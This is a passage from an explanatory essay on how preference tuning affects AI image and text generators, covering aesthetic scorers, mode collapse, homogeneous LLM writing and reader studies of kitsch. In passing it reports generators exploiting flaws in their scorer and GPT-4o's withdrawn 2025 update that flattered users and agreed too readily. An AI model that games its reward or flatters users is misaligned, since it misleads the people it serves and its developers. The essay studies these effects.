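To score highly, a scene probably has to be conventional as well as recognisable. Dalí's melting clocks are easy to identify, yet his median score is below Picasso's.

No work from the museum's departments of African, Islamic, Egyptian or Greek and Roman art scored 6.5 or higher, and Taylor and colleagues describe the predictor as having an "imperial gaze". But these departments hold mostly objects, and objects scored badly regardless of origin. Only one of 37,709 European sculptures and decorative pieces reached 6.5, and none of the 7,260 pieces of arms and armour did. Taylor and colleagues accept that a bias towards flat, figurative pictures may explain part of the gap.

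The predictor was trained on ratings from people whose taste was unlikely to match the general public's. About 60% of its training pictures were photographs from DPChallenge, an English-language competition site, where members gave each photograph an average of 210 ratings between 2002 and 2012. Another 34% were AI-generated pictures rated by 294 AI enthusiasts, the 50 most active of whom supplied 87% of those ratings. Eighteen volunteers rated the remaining 6%. Schuhmann weighted the three sets by looking at the results and following his own taste. Since few of the training pictures were paintings, a low score for an abstract canvas may partly reflect a lack of similar examples.

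Even so, the photographers' ratings show two tendencies that theories of kitsch would predict. The researchers who collected the DPChallenge photographs found that entries for contests on negative themes, such as fear, tended to get lower ratings, even though a fear contest calls for frightening pictures. They also found that the photographs that divided voters most tended to be unconventional. Schuhmann trained the predictor on average ratings, which can't distinguish a photograph that everyone finds middling from one that half the voters love and half hate.

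In LAION's training set, captions of images that score above 6.5 mention women more often than chance would predict, and men less often. Taylor and colleagues connect this with the critic John Berger's argument that Western painters made images of women to flatter a male viewer.

### Prompts that ask for ugliness

An aesthetic predictor scores a picture without using the prompt, so it can't account for a request for a grim picture. Preference scorers do use the prompt, which allows a fairer test. Guo and colleagues used 300 captions of everyday photographs and a guide for human raters that defines bad lighting, bad colour and so on. For each caption, they randomly picked two to four of twelve qualities, then had a language model rewrite the caption to request the bad version of each quality. One rewritten prompt specifies rough smudges and objects that look broken.

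Generators then made one picture from the original caption and one from the rewritten prompt. The researchers used Qwen3-VL, a large vision-language model, to judge which picture fitted the rewritten prompt better. Its judgements agreed well with human raters' judgements, at 0.80 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers then checked whether each preference scorer gave the better-fitting picture the higher score.

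The comparison included CLIP-L and BLIP-L, two models trained only to match pictures with captions. CLIP-L gave the fitting picture the higher score 91% of the time, and BLIP-L did so more than 96% of the time. The preference scorers did so less often, with PickScore at 85%, ImageReward at 76%, HPSv2.1 at 57% and HPSv3 at 38%. In almost all of these pairs the fitting picture was the unattractive one, so HPSv3 usually gave the higher score to the prettier picture, even though the prompt asked for an ugly one.

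Several of the preference scorers, including PickScore and ImageReward, are versions of models like CLIP and BLIP trained further on people's choices. So the scorers' lower results are unlikely to come from trouble understanding long prompts.

The results differ too much to support a claim about preference scorers in general. PickScore did as well as GPT-5-Chat, a general-purpose AI model that Guo and colleagues tested as a second judge (although they counted GPT-5-Chat's ties as votes for the prettier picture). HPSv3, the newest of its family, did worst. To remove disagreement from its data, its makers accepted only raters who agreed with professional artists at least 80% of the time, and trained only on pairs where confidence in the raters' verdict was above 95%. In the earlier example of two groups with opposite tastes, harbours beat abstraction by only 61 to 39, so HPSv3's makers would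 probably have discarded that pair. HPSv3's bias is therefore more likely to come from training only on choices that nearly everyone makes the same way, such as a sharp picture over a blurred one, than from a compromise between opposite tastes.

One objection is that the rewritten prompts call for technical faults, which a scorer should mark down. Guo and colleagues reply that only lack of clarity might count as a fault, and that photographers often blur pictures on purpose. That is true, but a random combination of noise, murky colour and broken objects has no purpose, and few artists would ask for it.

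Their test on real photographs is more convincing. It used 2,928 DPChallenge photographs with deliberate blur, film grain, extreme exposure and similar effects. A language model wrote two captions for each, one describing the content and style and the other only the content. A generator then made a clean picture from the content-only caption. HPSv3, whose scores mostly run from 0 to 15, scored the clean pictures 5.9 points higher on average, even when the prompt described the photograph's style, which the clean pictures lacked. For photographs that looked like damaged or ageing film, the gap was 13.2 points.

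HPSv3 also gives low scores to well-known paintings. Edvard Munch's *The Scream* scores 5.23, while polished AI pictures typically score between 10 and 15. *The Scream* depicts terror, but a gloomy subject can't fully explain such low scores. On a conference poster, Guo and colleagues report a score of 1.73 for Matisse's *Luxe, Calme et Volupté*, which shows bathers picnicking by a sunlit sea. Matisse painted the scene in separate dabs of bright colour, so the low score probably reflects the unusual form.

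Guo and colleagues also scored about 10,000 paintings, which averaged 5.86. An image generator with that average would have ranked tenth out of twelve on HPSv3's own ranking in August 2025. To check that a model could interpret the paintings, they had BLIP match them with their captions, which it did almost perfectly. But BLIP is a different model, so this result shows that the captions were accurate, not that HPSv3 could interpret the paintings it scored. HPSv3's makers also designed it to rank generated pictures, not museum paintings. The low scores matter mainly when developers use HPSv3 to tune a generator that people will ask for paintings.

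In a test of facial expressions, which involved no technical faults, Guo and colleagues generated pictures of happy people, then used Google's image model Nano Banana to make them sad, angry or fearful while trying to leave everything else unchanged. When the prompt asked for anger, HPSv3 scored the angry face above the happy one 19% of the time. It scored the requested expression higher 32% of the time for fear and 44% for sadness. BLIP did so 96% of the time for anger, 79% for fear and 95% for sadness. HPSv2 was much less biased than HPSv3, at 70%, 64% and 88% respectively.

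However, the happy face was always the original, and the others were edits. If editing leaves slight flaws, HPSv3 may have scored the edited faces lower partly because of them. Editing angry originals into happy faces would show whether it did.

### What the tuned generators draw

A biased scorer matters only if tuning passes the bias on to a generator. Guo and colleagues compared several open generators with versions that developers had tuned further. DanceFlux, for example, is the generator Flux Dev, tuned further on HPSv2.1 and on CLIP's measure of how well a picture fits its prompt. Guo and colleagues used HPSv3 to score the pictures from both kinds of prompt, always against the ordinary caption. HPSv3's bias is useful here because it should give a low score to a picture that is supposed to be ugly.

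| Generator | What developers tuned it on | Average score, ordinary prompt | Average score, unattractive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flux Dev | not disclosed | 12.2 | 9.1 |
| DanceFlux | HPSv2.1 and CLIP | 13.9 | 12.8 |
| SD3.5-M | starting point for the next two | 11.7 | 6.5 |
| SD3.5-M, PickScore version | PickScore | 13.5 | 10.7 |
| SD3.5-M, GenEval version | correct objects, colours and positions | 11.5 | 6.6 |
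| FLUX.1 Krea | the Krea team's own preferences | 12.1 | 7.7 |
| Nano Banana | not disclosed | 12.1 | 2.7 |

DanceFlux's pictures for the unattractive prompts score higher than Flux Dev's pictures for the ordinary ones. About 64% of the time, the judge found that DanceFlux's picture for an unattractive prompt matched that prompt no better than its picture for the ordinary caption did. The generator returns much the same pleasing picture whatever the user wants, as Broch's account of recipes predicts.

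The version of SD3.5-M (Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium) tuned on PickScore made much prettier pictures than the untuned model when prompts asked for unattractive ones (10.7 against 6.5), but the judge did not find that it failed these prompts significantly more often. The judge gave credit for any move in the requested direction, however small. A user who asks this version for a bleak picture will probably get one that is bleaker than its usual output but still rather attractive.

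PickScore was also much better than HPSv2.1 at identifying the picture that fit the prompt. This suggests that how closely a generator follows prompts depends on whether its scorer rewards pictures for matching them. But there are only two generators to compare, and they started from different models, so something else could explain the difference.

Guo and colleagues compared cheerful and bleak prompts directly by writing 30 neutral prompts and adding "happy", "sad", "angry" or "fearful" to each. They cropped each picture to the face and had BLIP score how well it showed the emotion. Flux Dev scored between 0.48 and 0.51 for all four emotions. The tuned model, DanceFlux, started from the same random noise and scored 0.61 for happiness, 0.36 for sadness, 0.33 for fear and 0.27 for anger. Because tuning improved the happy faces and made the others worse, a general decline in following instructions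 can't explain the result.

DanceFlux may also soften social criticism. Guo and colleagues gave it prompts about war, censorship and pollution, including one for a masked child beside a polluted river. They report in a poster that DanceFlux removed the criticism while FLUX.1 Krea kept it, and that HPSv3 scored DanceFlux's picture higher in all 20 pairs. Kundera thought that kitsch excludes whatever people find unacceptable about life, and a pretty picture of a polluted river would be a good example.

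But other tuned generators do follow prompts for unattractive pictures. On an earlier poster, Guo and colleagues show eight such prompts, including one for a flat, blurry pizza. FLUX.1 Krea produced the requested qualities, and DanceFlux produced none of them. Guo and colleagues chose these eight as illustrations, so the success rate means little. Krea also tuned its generator on human preferences, but it used its own team's taste and started from a less heavily tuned model. Nano Banana followed the unattractive prompts best. Google hasn't disclosed how it trained Nano Banana, but its pictures for ordinary prompts score about as high as Flux Dev's, so a generator that makes attractive pictures by default can still make ugly ones on request.

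Guo and colleagues also suspect that Flux Dev had already had some aesthetic tuning before it became the basis for DanceFlux. If so, comparing the two shows the effect of further tuning and understates how much DanceFlux differs from an untuned base model.

### Different prompts, the same look

DanceFlux's developers tuned it with a method called DanceGRPO. Chen, Hu and colleagues applied this method and two others to the same Flux model, using HPSv2.1 as the only score (*Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). They then gave each version 3,200 prompts that asked for different kinds of people, artistic styles, layouts and lighting, so a generator that follows the prompts should produce a wide range of pictures.

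Flux scored 0.179 before tuning on a measure of how many artistic styles its pictures covered. It scored 0.130 after tuning with DanceGRPO and 0.044 after tuning with Flow-GRPO. The range of lighting and tone fell from 0.408 to 0.259 with DanceGRPO and 0.168 with Flow-GRPO. Pictures for different prompts became more alike, which also meant that the generator failed to follow instructions. Prompts for different people produced nearly identical faces, and prompts for a dark or black-and-white photograph produced the generator's usual look.

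The third method, SRPO, raised style coverage to 0.234. But the SRPO version scored slightly lower than the untuned model on HPSv2.1, the measure it was tuned on (0.296 against 0.310), so it doesn't show that a generator can gain approval without losing range. The two versions that raised their HPSv2.1 scores both lost range.

People probably wouldn't like what those two versions gained. Chen and colleagues describe the pictures as overly smooth and glossy, and say that people wouldn't rate them as highly as HPSv2.1 does. One prompt for a minimalist picture produced an oily, overworked one that still got a high score. A separate aesthetic predictor also gave both versions lower scores than the untuned model, about 6.1 and 5.9 compared with 6.4.

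Kitsch has to please people, so the results are hard to explain as kitsch if the generator has learned to exploit a flaw in its scorer. The gloss may then raise the score without pleasing people. A painter of kitsch who kept adding varnish would notice when customers stopped buying, but the scorer stays fixed during this kind of tuning, so it would keep rewarding the gloss even if people disliked it.

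### Less variety, with or without the penalty

In *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026), Liu, Li and colleagues used a fixed set of prompts to measure how varied a generator's pictures were before and after tuning. They used DreamSim, a model that estimates how different two pictures look to people. SD3.5-M's variety score fell from 0.647 to 0.376 after tuning on PickScore, and to 0.387 after tuning on HPSv2. The score for Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older generator, fell further with PickScore, from 0.748 to 0.380. They also estimated how many distinct pictures a set effectively contains, and for SD3.5-M with PickScore this fell from about 73 to 36.

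PickScore did much better than HPSv2.1 and HPSv3 at recognising an ugly picture that fits its prompt, but tuning a generator on it still greatly reduced the variety of the pictures. A generator can follow prompts fairly well and still produce similar pictures. For example, someone who repeatedly asks for a sad woman may get one every time, but she may always look much the same.

The drift penalty made little difference. After tuning on PickScore, SD3.5-M scored 0.401 with the penalty and 0.376 without it. The obvious explanation is that the penalty was too light, and Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) suggest in *DiverseGRPO* that it also acts at the wrong time. An image generator removes noise in steps, and they found that the first third of the steps accounts for about two-thirds of the variety. These early steps settle the composition, while later ones add detail.

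The usual penalty divides the drift at each step by the randomness in that step. Since the randomness is greatest at the beginning, the penalty is weakest while the generator is settling the composition and strongest when only details remain. The composition can therefore become standardized while the penalty limits drift in the details, much as in Adorno's account of popular songs. None of these studies tested that comparison directly.

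*DiverseGRPO* also shows the loss of variety within a single prompt. After tuning without a drift penalty, requests for "a photo of a beautiful young woman, cute" produced nearly the same face from nearly the same angle. The paper attributes this to scoring each picture on its own. A picture's score doesn't drop when the generator has already produced forty others like it, so the most common kind of high-scoring picture takes up a growing share of the output, as Sinha and colleagues found on their grid. Human buyers differ because someone who already owns a kitten picture has less reason to buy a second.

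### Correct pictures and pretty ones

If tuning on any score reduces variety, a loss of variety after tuning for approval isn't evidence about approval in particular. In *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (2026), Zhang and Liu tested a version of SD3.5-M tuned only for correctness. Its score depended on whether an object detector found the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions, so human taste played no part. They generated eight pictures for each of 200 prompts and measured how much the eight differed. The average difference fell by a third, from 0.36 to 0.24.

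Some of this loss of variety is an improvement, because pictures can get a prompt such as "a cup to the left of an umbrella" wrong in many ways, and removing those errors reduces variety. But the loss went further, especially for prompts about positions, where the tuned model learned to put objects in the right places but used one stock layout. In a version tuned without the drift penalty, every picture acquired the same pale background, and different starting noise led to almost identical compositions. The score did not reward pale backgrounds, so a generator can develop a house style that nobody asked for or voted for.

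Guo and colleagues also tested a version of SD3.5-M tuned for correctness, listed above as the GenEval version. It has the same base model and tuning method as the PickScore version, so comparing the two shows what tuning for approval adds. For ordinary prompts, the GenEval version's pictures scored 11.5 for attractiveness, about the same as the untuned model's 11.7, while the PickScore version's scored 13.5. For prompts for unattractive pictures, the GenEval version scored 6.6, the untuned model 6.5 and the PickScore version 10.7. Tuning on either score reduced variety, but only tuning for approval made the pictures prettier, including those that should have been ugly.

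This is the best evidence from images that training for approval has an effect beyond that of imitation. It only partly supports the prediction, because HPSv3 measured how attractive the pictures were, which need not make them kitsch. To find out whether the PickScore version makes more kitsch, an experimenter would have to show people its pictures beside those of the other two versions and ask which were kitschier.

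## Does preference tuning make AI writing more alike?

Tuning on PickScore made pictures prettier, even when the prompt asked for ugly ones. Prose doesn't have visual features like golden light, so anyone looking for the same effect in text has to start with what raters reward there.

Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Its operators use the Bradley-Terry formula to turn the votes into a ranking. In 2024 they added terms for each answer's length and for its headings, lists and bold text, to estimate how models would rank if their answers were alike in style. Length had the largest effect, and some models fell several places once the formula accounted for it. A longer answer may contain more of what the visitor wanted to know, but tuning a generator on these votes would encourage length whether or not it adds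 information.

Ratings can reward agreement too. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had limited flattery. The users who tried the new version before its release had liked it, though some expert testers felt it was slightly off.

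Reward models also give different scores to answers that people like equally. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 ratings for each of 750 answers to open-ended questions. Reward models' scores correlated less with the average human rating among answers that people rated about equally, and among answers that people disagreed about. Suppose people like two answers equally, but the reward model scores one of them 0.2 higher. With β at 0.1, tuning multiplies that answer's probability relative to the other's by exp(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4.

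### Time is a river

The "hivemind" in the title refers to a larger experiment, in which Jiang and colleagues asked more than 70 models 100 open-ended questions from real conversations with a chatbot, repeating each question 50 times per model. They report results for 25 of the models in detail. They scored each pair of answers for similarity in meaning, with 1 as the maximum.

When one model answered the same question 50 times, the average similarity between its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe iPhone cases. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen wrote the same motto for a self-help page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

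A similarity of 0.8 is hard to judge without a comparison. Answers to unrelated questions score between 0.1 and 0.2, but Jiang and colleagues say this gives only a sense of scale. For a fairer comparison, *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of answers to the same question that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs scored about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8, depending on how the researchers sorted the ideas. Pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often. So there is some convergence, but much less than the comparison with unrelated answers suggests.

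The two groups also disagree about the best-known example. Jiang and colleagues plotted the answers to "Write a metaphor about time" and saw a large cluster around the river and a smaller one around time as a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues reject this description, but they found even more repetition. In 2,150 answers from 43 of the original models, 90.2% used the river and 3.3% used weaving. Time was an extreme case. When they gave newer models twelve topics, including love, food and the internet, the most common idea for a topic made up about 48% of the answers that could be sorted by idea.

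People might also choose the river, which has been a metaphor for time since Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to test this by paying crowd workers for metaphors, but they dropped the results because they suspected LLMs had written most of the metaphors.

### Seven models and a hundred people

Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, did compare models with people, using three standard creativity tests. One asks for unusual uses for an object such as a fork. Another gives a starting word and asks for a chain of up to 20 words, each suggested by the one before. The third asks for ten words that are as unrelated as possible. They gave the tests to 102 people and 22 models, and based the main comparison on seven models from different companies. (PNAS Nexus published the study in 2026 as *Large language models are homogeneously creative*.)

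Taken one at a time, the models' answers were about as original as people's. But they differed much less from one another:

| Test | Average difference between two models | Average difference between two people |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual uses | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Word chain | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| Unrelated words | 0.67 | 0.82 |

Part of the gap on the first test came from how the answers were phrased. When Wenger and Kenett counted only one-word uses, the models scored 0.71 and the people 0.85, which halved the gap. Telling the models to be as bold and original as possible, and promising them $200 for the top score, raised their initial score from 0.46 to 0.58. Because some crowd workers might have used an LLM, the researchers also checked their human answers against those from other researchers' in-person tests, run before chatbots were common, and found them about equally varied.

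In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) asked 26 models and 500 people for legal judgements, such as how many minutes a typical police traffic stop should take. The answers were numbers, so their phrasing could not affect the comparison. The models' answers broadly tracked people's but were more alike.

Models may also be growing more alike over time. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) tested 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. On the test of unusual uses, the average difference between models from different companies fell from about 0.50 among the earliest releases to below 0.40 among the latest. On Jiang and colleagues' 100 questions, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. The cause could be shared training data or training on the output of other companies' models.

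None of these comparisons can isolate the effect of preference tuning, because they test finished assistants against people, and the two differ in many other ways.

### Before and after tuning

In an early study from 2023, Kirk and colleagues compared a model before and after preference tuning. According to Karouzos and colleagues, the study found that RLHF made the model's outputs more alike, both for the same prompt and across different prompts.

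*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared the base model Llama 3.1 with four tuned versions by asking each for a random whole number from 0 to 10. The tuned versions gave 7 far too often, and the version tuned by Meta, Llama's developer, gave it most of the time. Seven was also the base model's most common answer, but only by a little, so tuning exaggerated an existing bias.

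They also had the models play hide-and-seek against a program that had the model's probability of choosing each hiding place and always searched the most likely one. A perfectly random player would win about 86% of the rounds, and a perfectly predictable one would never win. The larger base model won 75.5%. After training to imitate example answers, it won 53.1%, and after further training with DPO, it won 34.9%.

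This result separates the two stages of tuning, which matters for the prediction that approval adds something to imitation. Karouzos and colleagues measured the same stages for Olmo 3 Think, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers directly. Their figures can be compared with those of Zhang and colleagues for poems by Tulu 3.

| Measure | Base model | After imitating example answers | After DPO |
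|---|---|---|---|
| Hide-and-seek wins, larger Llama 3.1 | 75.5% | 53.1% | 34.9% |
| Hide-and-seek wins, smaller Llama 3.1 | 66.9% | 40.9% | 25.0% |
| Variety of meaning, Olmo 3 Think (base = 100) | 100 | 38 | 34 |
| Variety of meaning, Olmo 3 Instruct (base = 100) | 100 | 62 | 39 |
| Variety of poems, Tulu 3 | 45.4% | 20.8% | 10.8% |

In every row, imitating example answers reduced variety more than DPO did. But DPO usually removed between a third and a half of the variety that remained. In Think it removed only about a tenth, probably because little was left. Think's example answers all came from two other AI models, and Karouzos and colleagues blame this narrow source for the steep early loss. Instruct began as a copy of Think after that loss, and it regained some variety when developers trained it on answers from a wider range of sources. So the imitation stage can increase a model's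 variety as well as reduce it, depending on the examples.

Fortier and colleagues found that DPO had a slight effect in the same two families, perhaps partly because of the questions they used. These came from Jiang and colleagues, and most of the answers already had a similarity above 0.7 before DPO, which left less room for an increase. The questions with the most uniform answers before DPO also had the most uniform answers after it.

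Their experiments on base models are a bigger challenge to the idea that approval causes the sameness, because a cheerful opening was enough to make these untuned models write like assistants. When they asked three base models to complete the words "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", the answers ranged from a rubber band to a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of the same words, Llama 3.1 chose a river 87% of the time, while Olmo 3 chose a thief 85% of the time and Qwen3 did so 76% of the time.

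The base models may have learned to write alike from chatbot output, which is now common on the web. Fortier and colleagues suspect that Qwen3, which converged most readily, was trained on more of this text. If so, the base models were imitating writing that raters' approval had already shaped. Researchers could check this by repeating the test on a base model trained only on text from before chatbots.

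West and Potts had people judge poems by the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1, which is the closest these studies come to measuring kitsch and not only sameness. The judges found the base models' poems the most original in every comparison, while the tuned models' poems seemed more pleasant but less original. This is roughly what Kulka's definition would predict, but the contest was small, so it offers only weak support.

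### Counting only the usable answers

A generator that produced random letters would score very well for variety. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, therefore measured variety in a way that gives credit only for good outputs. For a pair of stories, they multiplied three numbers between 0 and 1:

quality of story 1 × quality of story 2 × difference between them

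Suppose a base model's stories each score 0.3 for quality and differ from each other by 0.8. Each pair then scores 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8, or about 0.07. If a tuned model's stories each score 0.9 for quality but differ by only 0.3, each pair scores 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3, or about 0.24. The tuned model's score is more than three times as high, although its stories are much more alike.

A test with 100 creative writing prompts had a similar result. The preference-tuned models' stories were more alike in theme than those of the base models or of models trained only on example answers, but the preference-tuned models scored higher on diversity than both when the measure included quality scores.

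An AI model, GPT-4.1 mini, scored the stories for quality. If it gives high scores to the same qualities that raters preferred during tuning, the measure favours the tuned models. A strange but interesting story from a base model might then get a low score and hardly count.

Shypula and colleagues avoided this problem in a test on computer code. They gave models 108 open-ended programming tasks and counted a program as valid if it ran without errors and returned a result every time. Two programs counted as different if they gave different results for the same inputs. The preference-tuned models again produced more variety overall, because many more of their programs were valid. Among the valid programs alone, they produced more duplicates than models trained only on example answers.

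Karouzos and colleagues also tried to work out how much of the lost variety was only wrong answers. On one coding test, less than a tenth of the narrowing remained when they looked only at correct answers, so nearly all the variety that Olmo 3 had lost consisted of mistakes. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the narrowing remained. They couldn't make the same calculation for stories, because stories can't be marked correct or incorrect.

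Which measure is more useful depends on who is asking. Someone who wants twenty usable ideas for a story should probably choose a tuned model, since most of the base model's suggestions will be unusable. An editor who receives a thousand stories from people using the same tuned model may find them all competent but will notice how alike they are.

### Same words or same ideas?

Adorno thought that popular songs vary on the surface but share a structure. Programmers who use AI seem to do the opposite. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) examines 61,565 programs submitted between 2019 and mid-2026 to contests on Kaggle, a site where competitors solve data problems.

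Many of these programs set a "seed", a number that makes their random choices repeatable. Almost any number will do, but programmers have long liked 42, a joke from Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Among programs that set a seed, the share using 42 rose from about 42% when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 to 91.9% by May 2026.

The wording of the programs also became more alike after ChatGPT's release, especially variable names and the routine code for loading data and drawing charts. Burtch found no such trend in competitors' approaches or their choice of machine-learning methods. The finding about approaches is less certain, because they were also slightly more alike in contests where competitors seem to have used more AI. That effect was about half as large as the effect on wording.

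Burtch's explanation is that people converge on whatever they leave to the model. For example, a competitor tells the assistant which method to use but doesn't mention the random seed, so the assistant supplies 42. If so, fiction might turn out differently, because someone who types "write a story about grief" leaves the plot, characters and ending to the model.

In fiction, the evidence does favour Adorno. Tuned versions of Olmo 3 wrote stories that varied more in wording but less in meaning than the base model's. Karouzos and colleagues generated 16 stories for each prompt and estimated that these amounted to 6.9 distinct stories for the base model and about 2.6 for each tuned version. Shypula and colleagues found that preference tuning also made stories by models built on Llama more varied in wording and more alike in theme.

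The gain in varied wording may be less impressive than it looks, because base models often get stuck repeating a phrase, and a model that stops doing this will score higher. The loss of variety in theme is harder to explain away because two groups measured it in different ways. Karouzos and colleagues used numbers representing each story's meaning, while Shypula and colleagues had an AI judge compare the themes.

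Prompting can also add variety without adding many ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling images and avoiding clichés, one measure of the metaphors' spread more than tripled. The share of the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%, but the effective number of ideas per topic rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, an increase that could be due to chance. Many of the new metaphors were too obscure to sort by idea.

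Two stories can have similar themes but different plots. Fortier and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues that found the same plot elements recurring in LLM-generated stories. Zhang and colleagues' three stories about the vanishing Elara are an extreme example. But to show that tuning standardises plots, researchers would also have to count the plots and endings in a base model's stories.

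Readers who have studied AI fiction closely complain about its details as much as its plots. The blog Astral Codex Ten reports the findings of two writers, Nostalgebraist and Coagulopath, who read stories by the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and an experimental OpenAI model. They kept finding the same few images, such as shadows, echoes, whispers and heartbeats, and sentences that join something abstract to something concrete. In one story, a jar of laughter shatters and the sound pools on the floorboards like amber. In another, a woman's shadow unspools from her feet and coils under the kitchen table.

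Eco would have recognised the method from the Brunhilde page, where the night, the wind and the sea served the same purpose. These details also fit Adorno's idea of pseudo-individualization better than varied wording does. A jar of laughter seems to make a story distinctive, but it comes from a standard stock, like the trumpet solo that only sounds improvised. The shadow could be more than a gimmick if the rest of the story depended on it.

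Astral Codex Ten guesses that RLHF is to blame. Raters with little literary training may have rewarded sentences that impress for half a second, so the models learned to produce them constantly. Neither writer tested this by comparing the stories with a base model's. But the blog also quotes a Kenyan writer who learned a similar style at school, without any AI. Pupils had 40 minutes to write a composition, which an examiner marked out of 40. Their teachers taught them to open with a proverb and never to write "walked" when they could write "strode purposefully".

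## Do people find AI writing kitschy, and do they like it?

An AI generator can learn a style that its raters reward without other readers enjoying it or finding it kitschy. Klinge and colleagues asked ordinary readers about both. They describe their experiment as the first to show that people find LLM-written stories kitschier than human ones, though the result depends heavily on what readers take "kitschy" to mean.

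### Ten prize-winners and their doubles

The researchers chose ten stories of about 500 words each from the winners of a flash fiction competition, making sure some were kitschier than others. GPT-4o summarised each story's theme in fewer than 20 words, then wrote a new story of similar length from each summary alone.

In one of the human stories, Tom sits on a park bench for hours, sipping from a hidden bottle when no joggers are around. Once, drunk in a playground, he screamed for Bella while other parents hurried their children away, and he still doesn't know where she is. GPT-4o summarised this as a parent's "heartbreaking guilt and despair" after a loss caused by negligence and drink. From that summary it wrote a story in which Sam slumps in an armchair with a whiskey bottle in one hand and a stuffed lion in the other. His five-year-old daughter Ellie, who had golden curls, had begged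 him to come outside and play, but he was too drunk to get up, and a car killed her. By the end Sam feels a little resolve and thinks he might honour her memory by changing.

In a pilot study, 60 people read pairs of stories, without knowing who or what had written them, and picked the kitschier story in each pair. The AI stories got 50.7% of the 485 votes. But the readers had written down what they meant by "kitsch", and their definitions varied widely. Klinge and colleagues sorted these into four definitions. In the main study, 101 people each picked one of the four and used it to judge five pairs.

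| What the reader meant by kitsch | Readers in main study | Votes calling the AI story kitschier, pilot | Votes calling the AI story kitschier, main study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotionally charged | 35 | 68.2% | 85.1% |
| Easy to read and understand | 17 | 70.0% | 70.6% |
| Bad art | 22 | 31.0% | 31.8% |
| Quirky, for a niche taste | 27 | 38.9% | 42.2% |

Readers in the main study picked the AI story as kitschier in 59.5% of votes. That figure would have been different if more of them had defined kitsch as "bad art", so the results for each definition are more useful. The first two definitions are close to Kulka's conditions on emotion and recognition. The 52 readers who chose one of these picked the AI story in about 80% of their votes, compared with about 38% for the other 49 readers. Someone who thinks kitsch means bad writing and calls the human story kitschier is judging GPT-4o's story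 to be better written.

Readers also chose which story in each pair they had enjoyed more, and they picked the AI story 67% of the time. The share was between about 60% and 72% whichever definition of kitsch they had chosen. So readers who define kitsch roughly as Kulka does found the AI stories kitschier and still liked them better, as Schmalzried's account would predict.

### Did they like the stories because they were kitschy?

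Klinge and colleagues think this is one way to read their results. Among readers who defined kitsch as easy reading, those who judged the AI story kitschier had an 80% chance of preferring the AI story, compared with 52% for those who judged the human story kitschier. For readers who chose the emotional definition, the figures were 64% and 50%. The pattern reversed for readers who defined kitsch as bad art, with figures of 29% and 91%.

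Some of this pattern was built into the questions. The survey described the easy kind of kitsch as skilfully written and "pleasant to read", and the bad kind as possibly no fun to read. Readers who applied those descriptions faithfully would tend to produce the pattern that Klinge and colleagues found, even if ease had nothing to do with their enjoyment. The link was weaker for the emotional definition, which is a better test because it mentioned both the delight of sharing a feeling and the sense that a story is manipulating the reader's emotions.

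The summaries may also have biased the comparison. A person told to write about heartbreaking guilt and despair might well come up with a stuffed lion too, whereas whoever wrote the park bench story presumably had no such instruction. Having people write stories from the same summaries would show how much of the kitsch came from the model and how much from its instructions. The human stories had already impressed a jury, which made it harder for GPT-4o to compete on quality but perhaps easier to compete on popular appeal.

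Readers also judged the stories quickly. They took about 22 minutes over ten stories and the questions, and the instructions allowed them to vote before they had finished reading. Raters who compare outputs for preference tuning work at a similar pace, so the experiment is a better guide to which outputs they would choose than to which stories someone would want to reread.

All the AI stories came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which better models have long since replaced. Every story was short and in English. Klinge and colleagues point out that ideas of kitsch differ even within Europe, and they suspect that longer texts would give less clear results.

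For anyone interested in preference tuning, the study's biggest gap is that it didn't include a base model. Klinge and colleagues call the readers' enjoyment "a testament to the success of RLHF", but they only compared a tuned model with people. Their experiment can't show whether GPT-4o's stories would have been just as kitschy without the tuning, or too badly organised for anyone to enjoy.

*StoryScope* (2026), a comparison of AI and human fiction, suggests that Sam's story is fairly typical. Narrators explained the theme outright 77% of the time in AI stories and 52% of the time in human stories, so the difference is one of degree. The AI stories also moralised more and left fewer loose ends.

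AI stories used explicit emotion labels only 8% of the time, compared with 29% for human stories. A model would describe a tightening chest, a cold sweat and a dimming lamp instead of writing that a character "felt afraid". Many writing teachers tell students to show a feeling instead of naming it, but every reader can translate a tightening chest straight back into "afraid", much as they can with the rolling eyes that Musil noticed in silent films.

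### Easy reading and the need for comfort

Psychologists usually explain such preferences with the hedonic fluency model, from *Processing Fluency and Aesthetic Pleasure* (2004) by Reber, Schwarz and Winkielman. Earlier researchers had used fluency, or ease of processing, to explain why people come to like things they have seen before. Reber and his co-authors reasoned that, if so, anything else that makes processing easier should also increase liking, even at first sight, and they report experiments that support this.

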